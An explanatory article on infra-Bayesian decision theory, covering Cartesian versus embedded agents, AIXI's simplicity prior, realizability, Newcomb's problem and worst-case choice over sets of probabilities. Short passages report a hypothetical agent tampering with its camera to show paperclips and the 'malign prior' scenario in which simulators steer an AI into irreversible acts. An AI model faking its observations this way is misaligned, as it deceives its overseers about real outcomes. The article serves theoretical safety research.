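# Infra-Bayesian Decision Theory and the Bridge Transform

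## Background: agents outside and inside their world

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical theory of choice for agents that cannot put a single probability on everything that matters to them. It represents a belief as a set of probability distributions and recommends the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. The bridge transform is an operation within this theory that takes a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs and determines which programs the physical world runs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2021 so that an agent could look for its own program in a description of the world that does not mention the agent. They called the resulting framework infra-Bayesian physicalism, and it is now called Formal Computational Realism.

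### The Cartesian model

The usual model of an ideal agent has two parts, an agent and an environment, which interact only through actions and observations. At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation. Such an agent is called a *Cartesian agent*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

A *history* is a finite sequence of actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, and a history that runs to the end of the time horizon is a *destiny*. A *policy* π gives an action for every history, including histories that will never occur. An environment μ gives, for every history and next action, a probability for each possible observation. Together π and μ fix a probability for every destiny. A loss function L assigns each destiny a number, low for good outcomes, and E(L | π, μ) is the average loss of the policy in that environment. Since the agent does not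 know μ, it starts from a *prior* ζ, a probability for each environment it considers possible, and chooses the policy that minimises

Σ_μ ζ(μ) · E(L | π, μ).

Some authors maximise reward instead, which changes only the sign.

Suppose a room has two buttons, one of which makes a lamp flash. The agent gets two presses and loses 1 for each press that produces no flash. Its prior gives each button a probability of one half of being the one that works. Pressing left twice has an expected loss of 1, because the agent loses either 0 or 2 with equal probability. Pressing left and then switching if the lamp doesn't flash has an expected loss of ½. This better policy learns from the first press, although the formula contains no separate rule for learning. An agent that updated its prior by Bayes' rule after the first press and then planned again would make the same second press. In the Cartesian model,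 planning everything in advance always leads to the same actions as re-planning along the way.

### AIXI and the simplicity prior

The formula does not specify the prior. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a prior over every environment that a computer program can simulate. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), an environment program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), and AIXI drops a program once it contradicts the history. If two surviving programs are 100 and 110 bits long, the shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer.

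This weighting is called the *simplicity prior*, or the Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as the output of a universal computer whose input is coin flips, so each extra bit in a program is one more coin that has to land the right way. To choose an action, AIXI works backwards from the horizon. For each possible last action, it computes the weighted average of the reward over the surviving programs, and it keeps the action with the highest average. It then does the same one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

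AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under these weights, though another agent may do better in any particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). The weights depend on which universal computer one uses to measure length. Switching computers increases any measured length by at most the length of a fixed interpreter program. Theorists usually ignore this difference, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice.

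AIXI is an idealisation that cannot be built, because it is not computable. Every environment in its prior is computable, so none of them contains AIXI, and the agent has no hypothesis in which it is part of the world.

### Realizability

A prior is *realizable* when it gives positive weight to the true environment. Game theorists call much the same property a grain of truth.

Bayesian learning still offers a guarantee when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a hypothesis that began with weight w can beat the agent's combined forecast by at most log(1/w) in total prediction loss. If a 1,000-bit program starts with weight 2^-1000, its advantage is at most 1,000 bits, however long the agent runs. But this bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, which may all predict poorly.

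Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two thirds of the time or that it lands heads one third of the time, when the coin is actually fair. The agent starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Over a long run of tosses, the odds fluctuate without limit. At some point heads lead by ten, and the agent favours the heads-heavy hypothesis by over a thousand to one. Later tails lead by ten, and it favours the other hypothesis just as strongly. It never settles on either one, and both are false. The problem is worse for an agent's actions than for its predictions, because the optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant survey for AIXI's choices all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

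An agent smaller than its world cannot simply make that assumption. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Such a model may be too long for the agent to store, although a few short laws can generate an enormous world and a program can contain its own source code. The agent must also run the model faster than the world runs to get a forecast in time, even though running the model is one of the events it has to forecast. And if the agent would read the forecast of its next action and do the opposite, no forecast of that action can be correct.

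### Embedded agency and naturalized induction

Someone playing a video game is close to being a Cartesian agent. The player sees a screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. Demski and Garrabrant open with this example, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the same comparison for AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A tired driver deciding late at night whether to stop for coffee is inside the world they are reasoning about. The driver has to predict their own attention using the same brain whose attention is failing, while other drivers try to predict what the driver will do.

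The driver is an *embedded agent*, a part of the world it reasons about. It has no sharply defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than the world, can think about and alter itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed the problem of *embedded agency*, which is to understand in theory how such agents could reason and choose well.

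It is also unclear what choosing means for an embedded agent. A player outside the game can ask what the game would do in response to each button. But an embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world, and an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out that fact beforehand. If it becomes certain that it will not take action a, then P(a) = 0, and the probability of any result b given a, P(b and a)/P(a), is 0/0. This is undefined, so the agent cannot use it to compare a with its other options.

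The learning side of the problem, called *naturalized induction*, is how a reasoner should form and test hypotheses about a world that includes its own computation. Kosoy told the podcaster Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that, as far as Kosoy knew, the name came from MIRI. A Cartesian agent cannot describe a time before it existed, or an event that destroys or modifies it. It also cannot test a physical theory without *bridge rules*, which are added rules that translate a physical description of the world into one agent's observations and actions.

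One response is to keep the Bayesian prior but extend it to cover the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, which applies the simplicity prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so the agent has to explain its own actions too. This approach can fail even in an almost trivial environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. For certain uncomputable sequences of actions, the agent's forecasts of the reward never converge to the correct answer. This is weaker evidence against the approach than it sounds, because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the prior so that its probabilities sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments.

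*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. To secure a grain of truth, they use reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. These agents can form consistent expectations about one another, which AIXI cannot do. Reflective oracles require unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as the approach's only serious limitation.

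Infra-Bayesianism instead drops the realizability assumption. A hypothesis may leave some features of the world unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

### Newcomb's problem and the rival decision theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

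| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what the opaque box already holds and taking both always adds $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the opaque box, because learning that you had made that choice would be better news. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that choice and $11,000 given the choice to take both. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that would have looked best before any observation, which here is to take only the opaque box. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, also recommends taking only the opaque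 box. It treats the choice as setting the output of a decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model.

Taking one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The same structure also appears in less fanciful settings. Meulemans and colleagues discuss the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of one AI agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both copies defect if they reason causally, but if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, they cooperate and end up better off.

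A variant of Newcomb's problem distinguishes the theories further. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Causal and evidential reasoners who see the million take both boxes, because they already know what the boxes contain. A good predictor foresees this, so they seldom see the million. Updateless and functional reasoners leave the $1,000 and usually get the million. The Cartesian model can't represent this variant, because it lets an observation depend on actions already taken but not on what the policy would do at a history that may not occur.

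Demski and Garrabrant give a case with a shrewd opponent instead of a predictor. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may reveal it. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she reveals low cards, Bob can infer the high ones, so she loses nothing or $1, an average of 50 cents. If she never reveals, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. But once she is holding a low card, revealing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents. An agent that re-plans after looking will therefore reveal a low card, whereas the best plan made in advance, which updateless decision theory follows, is to keep it hidden.

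According to Demski and Garrabrant, the weak point of updateless decision theory is that it needs an earlier self who could foresee every possible situation. This is the realizability assumption again, and predictors make it especially hard to satisfy. Kosoy explained on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), that an agent cannot simulate a predictor that simulates it. Kosoy also said that nobody had ever fully formalised updateless decision theory, and that infra-Bayesianism handles at least a very large class of the problems behind it with complete mathematical precision. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that agents in the later framework follow functional decision theory, and that a causal version would be more complicated because it would need a definition of time or of a cause.

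### Chronology

Kosoy and Appel published the first infra-Bayesianism posts in 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. In these posts, they still assumed a Cartesian agent. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction* introduced the bridge transform in late 2021.

In 2024, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applied the bridge transform to physics to study which copies of an observing agent a quantum world contains. It warns that the framework is still somewhat tentative and that its definitions may change. One definition changed on 2 April 2025, when *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposed a second version of the bridge transform. This version removes the theory's most disputed constraint, the requirement that an agent's loss never rise because the world runs more computations. That post still uses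 the name Infra-Bayesian Physicalism, but Kosoy has since renamed the whole framework Formal Computational Realism.

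## Why a physical theory does not tell an agent what it will see

### Bridge rules

Fundamental physics describes the world in terms of fields or particles, but a Cartesian agent with a camera has to predict the brightness of each pixel. Its bridge rule must pick out one camera in the physical world and convert the state of the fields there into pixel values. It must also convert the agent's chosen action into something physical, such as the current in a robot arm.

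In a simple world, a marble moves clockwise around four positions, north, east, south and west, one step per second. This description is a complete physical theory of the world, but it doesn't determine what a one-pixel camera will record. That also depends on a bridge rule, which specifies the marble positions that light up the pixel. The camera records a flash every four seconds if the pixel lights up only at north, and every two seconds if it lights up at both north and south. An agent that sees a flash every two seconds can't tell whether it has the more complicated rule in this world or the simpler rule in a world with only two positions. Because a complicated bridge rule can make up for a wrong physical theory, the agent has to evaluate the theory and the rule together.

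The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−(p+s+b)), where p, s and b are the numbers of bits needed to specify its laws, initial state and bridge rule. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel made five complaints about Cartesian agents, most of which stem from the b bits needed for the bridge rule.

### The cost of a longer hypothesis

Kosoy told Filan that the translation from quantum fields to camera pixels is "something monstrous" compared with the elegant equations of the theory. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics, though far fewer than the full state of the universe. Each bit halves the starting weight of the true hypothesis, so the agent needs more evidence before it relies on that hypothesis.

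The standard reply is that learning a bridge rule adds little prediction loss. The bound on total prediction loss from the previous section applies to Solomonoff induction, the forecasting part of AIXI, so a 1,000-bit bridge rule can add at most 1,000 bits of loss over the agent's whole life. One uncompressed black-and-white frame from a one-megapixel camera contains a million bits. If the wrong bridge rules predict those pixels badly, a few frames could eliminate nearly all of those rules.

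Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that acts can do very badly even if its forecasts are nearly perfect. Their example is a game in which the agent must enter an n-digit password. It gets a reward if the password is right and tries again if it is wrong. With binary digits, the password takes only n bits to describe, but finding it takes on the order of 2^n tries. On average, the agent needs about 524,000 tries for 20 digits and about 550 billion for 40.

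The loss bound still holds in this game. An agent that starts with equal weight on every 20-digit password and never repeats a guess has a total prediction loss of exactly 20 bits, whichever try succeeds. While its guesses fail, it correctly forecasts that the next one will probably fail too, but it earns nothing. The example refutes the claim that a short description guarantees quick learning. It doesn't show how slowly an agent would learn a real bridge rule, because the password is an extreme case in which each failed guess rules out only one candidate, while a single camera frame can rule out many bridge rules.

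The second part of the reply concerns rare mistakes, since the bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a false hypothesis is 500 bits shorter than the true one and makes the same predictions until one critical day. It starts with 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) times the weight, and years of identical predictions leave that ratio unchanged. On the critical day the agent trusts the false hypothesis and takes the entire 500-bit loss in one forecast, which the bound allows. A more cautious learner could refuse to act until all its plausible hypotheses agree. But it would have to count hypotheses as plausible even when they are 2^500 times less likely than the most likely one, and so many would qualify that it would hardly ever act.

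### Simple laws and complicated observations

Scientists prefer simple theories because they expect the world to follow simple laws, or at least to contain simple patterns. The simplicity prior is supposed to capture this preference. However, a Cartesian agent applies this prior to whole environments, including the bridge rule, and the true environment as a whole is not simple even if the laws of physics are. Kosoy asked why a bias towards simplicity should work at all if the correct hypothesis isn't simple.

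The agent has no initial reason to think it is a computer. An interface between the laws of physics and a random clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits to specify as an interface to a robot's camera. Before its first observation, the agent therefore considers it about equally plausible that it is the dust or the robot. A Cartesian hypothesis doesn't require the thing that receives the observations to be running the agent's program, so the agent doesn't rule out the dust for computing nothing, as a person would.

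One could object that the state of the universe adds even more bits than the bridge rule does, and nobody takes this as a reason to give up on simplicity. Kosoy and Appel accept the comparison, but answer that once an agent knows the laws and the bridge rule, learning the state of the universe as well seems to raise no new difficulty in principle. So the complaint is a reason for suspicion more than a proof of harm, since a prior can work well even if it doesn't match the reasoning that originally justified it.

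### The towel over the camera

If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. Kosoy asks how an AIXI-like agent should judge the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes.

A physicist would reject this hypothesis immediately. Whether these particular pixels are black depends on an enormous number of particles in one unremarkable object, so a physical law that included this condition would be extremely long. But a Cartesian hypothesis is stated in terms of pixels, so it can express the same condition in perhaps a line of code. If the exception adds 20 bits, the strange hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Observations made before the towel lands can't change that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical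 predictions until then.

Even a one-in-a-million probability can affect the agent's decisions. An agent that minimises expected loss would accept a guaranteed loss of 1 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, unless an equally likely exception with the opposite effect cancelled it out. There are also many such exceptions. If the agent sees that physics still holds after one blackout, it can drop the hypothesis about the first blackout, but it still has hypotheses about the second one, or about when every pixel turns red. It will always be more uncertain than it should be about what follows an event that is simple to describe in pixels.

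Bensinger (2014) discusses a related confusion in the comments on *Bridge Collapse*. A Cartesian agent designed to want paperclips in the world, not just the sight of them, might still tamper with its camera so that it shows paperclips. Because the agent doesn't treat the camera as an ordinary physical object, it could mistake tampering with it for changing the world.

### An agent's own origin as evidence

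Kosoy and Appel's fourth complaint is that a Cartesian agent treats its own existence as given, so it can't count a theory's explanation of that existence as evidence for the theory. People do count such an explanation in favour of the theory of evolution, and they can then use the theory for other purposes, such as predicting that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

Suppose one theory implies that intelligent life arises on one in ten planets like ours, and another implies one in a million. A reasoner that counts its own existence as an observation about this planet shifts its odds by a factor of 100,000 towards the first theory. A Cartesian agent assigns probability 1 to its own existence under both theories, so its odds don't change. Orseau and Ring (2012) write in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that the agent in the traditional model "is simply assumed to exist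 from the very first step".

The agent can still learn about its past. A program in AIXI's prior can simulate billions of years of history before it outputs the first observation, and the agent may come to favour that program because it predicts fossils and bacteria well. But the program gets no extra weight for simulating a history that produces the agent. How much it should get is unclear, since philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) expected a proper theory of naturalized induction to help with that question.

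### Hypotheses about being simulated

The last complaint is that the simplicity prior can be "malign", an argument Kosoy attributes to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a universe with simple laws contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours. They could simulate the observations of a powerful AI here and record the result somewhere easy to describe in terms of their physics. The AI then has two hypotheses that fit its observations equally well: that it is an ordinary machine in our universe, which requires a long bridge rule, or that its observations come from the simulation, which requires only a short one.

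If the second hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, the AI considers it 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. Whoever runs the simulation then controls what the AI expects to happen next. They can make a false prediction on one critical day, and although it will eventually fail, the AI may by then have acted on it irreversibly.

Kosoy admits that the scenario sounds absurd, but finds it more convincing on reflection. It assumes that the AI understands the simulators well enough to predict what they want, and that the bits saved on the bridge rule outnumber those needed to describe the simulators' universe and the place in it where they keep the record. Nobody has calculated these lengths, and the figure of 100 bits is Kosoy's illustration.

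Even without attackers, the AI's reasoning is strange, because its designers could look at the same evidence and have no reason to conclude that the AI is in a simulation. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem implies that reasoners with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for the same event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Kosoy's explanation is that Cartesian agents don't really have the same prior, because each defines its prior from its own point of view.

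### Could a Cartesian agent learn that it is physical?

V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post, doubted that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalistic agents was fundamental. If the best model of the environment includes a model of the agent, a smart enough agent will learn that model, provided it doesn't destroy itself in the process. People intuitively believe at first that mind and body are separate, yet they learn that drugs and brain injuries affect how they think.

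AIXI itself can't do this. As Kosoy explained to Filan, a hypothesis that locates the agent by its program has to contain that program, and AIXI has no finite program because it is uncomputable. V_V had already conceded this and was defending computable versions of AIXI. Soares shows that an obvious computable version also fails. This version is a predictor that considers only environments whose programs are shorter than some limit and run for at most t steps between observations. Evaluating all of them takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains it must also run for more than t steps. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to every world in which it exists.

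Neither argument covers every possible design. Kosoy allows that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover a physical view of itself if the computer could run a short version of its program. Kosoy thinks that analysing such an agent's eventual beliefs would still require a non-Cartesian theory.

Soares also describes a situation that a Cartesian agent can't represent even with a perfect bridge rule for its camera and motors. A box contains ten prizes. The agent may take one, or it may do a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward is therefore 0, 1 or 10, and it depends partly on how much heat the agent gives off while it thinks. A Cartesian environment receives only the agent's action, not the computation that produced it.

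### Earlier attempts

Orseau and Ring had tried to remove the boundary altogether. They first considered an agent whose program and memory sit inside the environment, where the environment can rewrite them, while an outside computer still runs the program. In their full model, *space-time embedded intelligence*, the environment runs the program too. There are no separate actions and observations, only the successive contents π₁, π₂, … of the part of the world that starts out as the agent. The value of a sequence of contents up to step t − 1 is

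V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ gives the probability of the next contents, u scores the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to a fixed length.

In one example, the world is a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it scores 1 for each step that the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them. This agent can die, and it can't use more computing power than its world provides.

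The problem is that ρ must describe the universe before anyone can compare programs. Soares objected that the designer must supply a distribution that already captures our beliefs about the environment, so the model explains little about how an agent could learn them. Orseau and Ring themselves wrote that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". Wyeth and Hutter were not convinced that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

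MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who found another problem when such an agent uses formal logic to reason about its future versions. A naive design can put off an important task forever, because at each step the agent trusts a later version to do it. Kosoy told Filan that the space-time approach never really became popular and that its inventors did little to develop it further.

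Kosoy had also made an earlier attempt, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). It gives the agent an "innate model", a rough initial picture of a universe that already contains the agent. A hypothesis H of length L(H) gets the weight

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

where t(H) is how long H stays compatible with the innate model and t is how long the designer expects that model to hold. A hypothesis that contradicts the innate model from the start gets no weight, and one that agrees with it for a period of length t gets about 63% of its usual weight. This makes the agent a physical part of the universe, but the designer has to provide the innate model, the number t and a rule for reading the agent's program off the state of the universe.

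That last rule is also a kind of bridge rule. To avoid bridge rules, a theory needs a general definition of what it means for a physical world to run a given program. In 2015, Soares listed this definition among the open questions of naturalized induction and noted that people's intuitions about it had been hard to formalise.

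## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, and choice by the worst case

### Two urns

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed urns like these in 1961. Many people would rather draw from the first urn if red wins a prize, and also if black wins. No single probability explains both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the second urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to one.

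Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Infra-Bayesianism represents it with a set of probabilities. For the second urn, the set contains every probability of red from 0 to 1, while for the first urn it contains only ½. If the agent learns that the second urn has at most 25 red balls, its set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to ¼.

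A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). Suppose the agent knows only that the second urn has either at most 25 red balls or at least 75. The probabilities from 0 to ¼ and from ¾ to 1 don't form a convex set, because an equal mixture of ¼ and ¾ is ½. The agent can add the probabilities between ¼ and ¾ without changing any of its choices, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between the expected losses of its parts and so is never worse than the worst of them.

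The agent chooses the option whose worst expected loss is lowest. Say it loses 1 if it fails to win the prize and 0 otherwise. Drawing from the first urn then has an expected loss of 0.5. Drawing from the second has an expected loss anywhere from 0 to 1, so its worst case is 1 for either colour. The agent therefore prefers the first urn both times, as many people do. If it knew that the second urn had between 40 and 60 red balls, the worst case for that urn would be 0.6.

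The agent could also toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Its expected loss on the second urn would then be ½, whatever the urn contained. Infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic, so the coin has to be part of the environment, and the agent gets this benefit only if it believes that the coin is fair and independent of the urn.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) describes this kind of choice as a zero-sum game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary then picks a distribution from the credal set for that action. The adversary is only a way to picture the worst case, and the agent doesn't have to believe that anyone is working against it.

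### Contributions and ultracontributions

Kosoy and Appel now advise readers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* rather than their own *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, because the notation in the latter is out of date. Both versions of the theory need something more general than a credal set, so that a belief can include possibilities that turn out to be contradictory.

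A *contribution* θ on a finite set X gives each element x a weight θ(x) of at least 0, and the weights sum to at most 1. If they sum to 1, the contribution is an ordinary probability distribution. If they sum to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is the probability of a logical contradiction, as Gelb explains in the fifth part of the sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*.

An *ultracontribution* Θ is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that is also *downward closed*. This means that if Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that has no greater weight at any point. Gelb calls the same object a supracontribution. For a loss function L with values between 0 and 1, the worst-case expected loss is

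Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of θ(L), where θ(L) = Σ_x θ(x) · L(x).

For an urn of 100 balls, between 40 and 60 of them red, Θ contains the distributions that give red a probability from 0.4 to 0.6, along with every contribution obtained by reducing their weights. If the loss L is 1 for red and 0 for black, the maximum expected loss Θ(L) is 0.6. The smaller contributions don't change this maximum, because reducing a weight can't increase a weighted sum of non-negative losses.

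Downward closure lets a distribution belong partially to a belief. Its degree of membership is the largest p for which Θ contains the distribution multiplied by p. Suppose Θ consists of the contributions with at most 0.5 on red and at most 0.3 on black. The distribution that gives each colour ½ is then a member to degree 0.6, because multiplying it by 0.6 puts 0.3 on black, the most Θ allows.

The smallest ultracontribution, ⊥, contains only the contribution whose weights are all zero. Its expected loss is 0 for every loss function, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. The infra-Bayesian solution of Newcomb's problem depends on this counterintuitive result.

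### Operations on beliefs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* builds the bridge transform from a few operations on ultracontributions. A program that outputs 0 or 1 and a lamp that is off or on are enough to illustrate them. The numbers below omit the smaller contributions that downward closure adds.

*Total uncertainty* over a set A, written ⊤_A, contains every contribution that has no weight outside A. If the agent has no idea what the program outputs, its belief is ⊤_{0,1}, and its worst-case loss is the larger of L(0) and L(1). If the agent knows that the output is 1, its belief is ⊤_{1}, and its worst-case loss is L(1).

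The *pushforward* uses a function s to turn a belief about x into a belief about y = s(x). The weight of y is the total weight of every x that s sends to y. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, and the agent gives output 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The pushforward gives "on" the same range. If a faulty switch keeps the lamp on for either output, both weights go to "on", and the agent is certain that the lamp is on but still uncertain about the program's output.

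The *semidirect product* Θ⋉Ξ combines a belief Θ about x with a rule Ξ that gives a belief about y for each x. Its members have the form θ(x) · κ(x; y), where θ comes from Θ and κ(x) comes from Ξ(x). Suppose the outputs 0 and 1 are equally likely, the lamp is always off after a 0, and it is on with a probability between 0.8 and 1 after a 1. The joint belief puts ½ on (0, off), between 0.4 and 0.5 on (1, on), and the remainder on (1, off). If the agent loses 1 whenever the lamp is off, its worst-case loss is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

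*Projection* drops one variable by adding up the weights over its values. Dropping the program's output from this joint belief leaves the belief that the lamp is on with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5.

*Conjunction* with an event A, written Θ ∩ ⊤_A, keeps only the members of Θ that have no weight outside A. Because Θ is downward closed, this is equivalent to setting the weights outside A to zero. If the agent thinks the two outputs are equally likely, conjunction with "the output is 1" leaves a weight of at most ½ on 1. Bayes' rule would scale this back up to 1, but conjunction does not, so the expected loss is ½ · L(1). If the agent is totally uncertain about the output, the same conjunction leaves ⊤_{1}, and the expected loss is the full L(1). An agent that is totally uncertain about something can therefore suppose that it is true without losing any weight.

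### Why an average is not enough

In both interviews, Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't average over the credal set and go back to a single distribution. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent can learn, while the odd-numbered bits are too complicated for it.

Suppose, for example, that every even bit is 0 and that 90% of the odd bits are 0. A Bayesian agent starts by giving two hypotheses equal probability. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under the 80% hypothesis, every bit has an independent 80% chance of being 0. After 200 bits, the agent has seen 190 zeros and 10 ones. The fair-coin hypothesis assigned this sequence a probability of 2^(−100), and the 80% hypothesis assigned it 0.8^190 × 0.2^10, which is about 50,000 times as much. So the agent now expects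 a fifth of the even bits to be 1, even though it has never seen a 1 in an even position and one of its initial hypotheses was exactly right about the even bits. As Kosoy told Filan, the agent's bad model of the odd bits stops it from learning the even ones.

An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "all even bits are 0" without assuming anything about the odd bits. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions with this property, including ones whose odd bits no computer could generate. Its rival is the set of all distributions in which each even bit has an independent 80% chance of being 0, whatever the odd bits do. Each set has a member that predicts the observed odd bits with certainty, so the odd bits no longer affect the comparison. The highest probability that any member assigns to the 200 observed bits is 1 for the correct set and 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion, for the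 rival.

The agent still has an ordinary prior ζ, but each of its hypotheses Θᵢ is now a set. It minimises Σᵢ ζ(i) · Θᵢ(L), where each Θᵢ(L) depends on the agent's policy. If a policy has a worst-case loss of 0.3 under some hypothesis, and the true environment is in that set, the policy's true expected loss is at most 0.3. An average doesn't guarantee this, because averaging over all the possible contents of the second urn gives a bet on red an expected loss of ½, but the true loss is 1 if every ball is black. Kosoy adds that it isn't clear what the average of a set means when the space has infinitely many dimensions.

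### Updating on an observation

Kosoy told Filan that applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set after each observation is not *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the agent may abandon an earlier plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

For example, suppose one coin is fair and the agent is totally uncertain about the bias of another. Someone tosses both independently and tells the agent whether they match. The agent can then bet that the fair coin landed heads, losing 1 if it is wrong, or decline and lose 0.6. Before the toss, the better plan is to bet regardless of what the agent hears, for an expected loss of ½. But if the coins match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the other coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After the update, the worst-case expected loss from betting is 1, so the agent declines. It also declines if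 the coins differ, so it always loses 0.6.

Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this because it doesn't scale the remaining probabilities back up to 1, and it keeps a record of the loss the agent would have had if it had observed something else. Let u be the other coin's chance of heads. When the coins match, the bet loses if both are tails, which has a weight of ½(1 − u). If they had differed, the planned bet would have lost with a weight of ½u. The total is ½ for every u. Declining after a match would contribute ½ × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.3 + ½u, which is 0.8 in the worst case. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. Under this rule, however, the agent can't update its beliefs without using its loss function and its plans for events that didn't happen.

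Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, which is listed in Filan's show notes. Gilboa and Schmeidler expressed the rule as a ranking of policies. Kosoy and Appel restated it with sets of measures and combined it with reinforcement learning theory and problems like Newcomb's.

### Newcomb's problem

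The agent starts with total uncertainty about its own policy, which is either to take one box or to take both. The predictor's rule is to fill the opaque box if the policy is to take one box and to leave it empty otherwise. The semidirect product of the agent's initial belief and this rule is total uncertainty over two possibilities, (one box, full) and (both boxes, empty). The agent then takes the conjunction of this joint belief with each policy in turn.

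The loss is the amount by which the agent's payoff falls short of $1,001,000, as a fraction of that sum. Conjunction with taking one box leaves only the outcome (one box, full), which pays $1,000,000, so the loss is about 0.001. Conjunction with taking both boxes leaves only (both boxes, empty), which pays $1,000, so the loss is about 0.999. The agent therefore takes one box. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the losses become about 0.011 and 0.989, and the agent still takes one box.

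To do this, the agent only needs a hypothesis about how the contents of the box depend on its policy. It doesn't have to simulate the predictor, which can be arbitrarily complicated in other respects.

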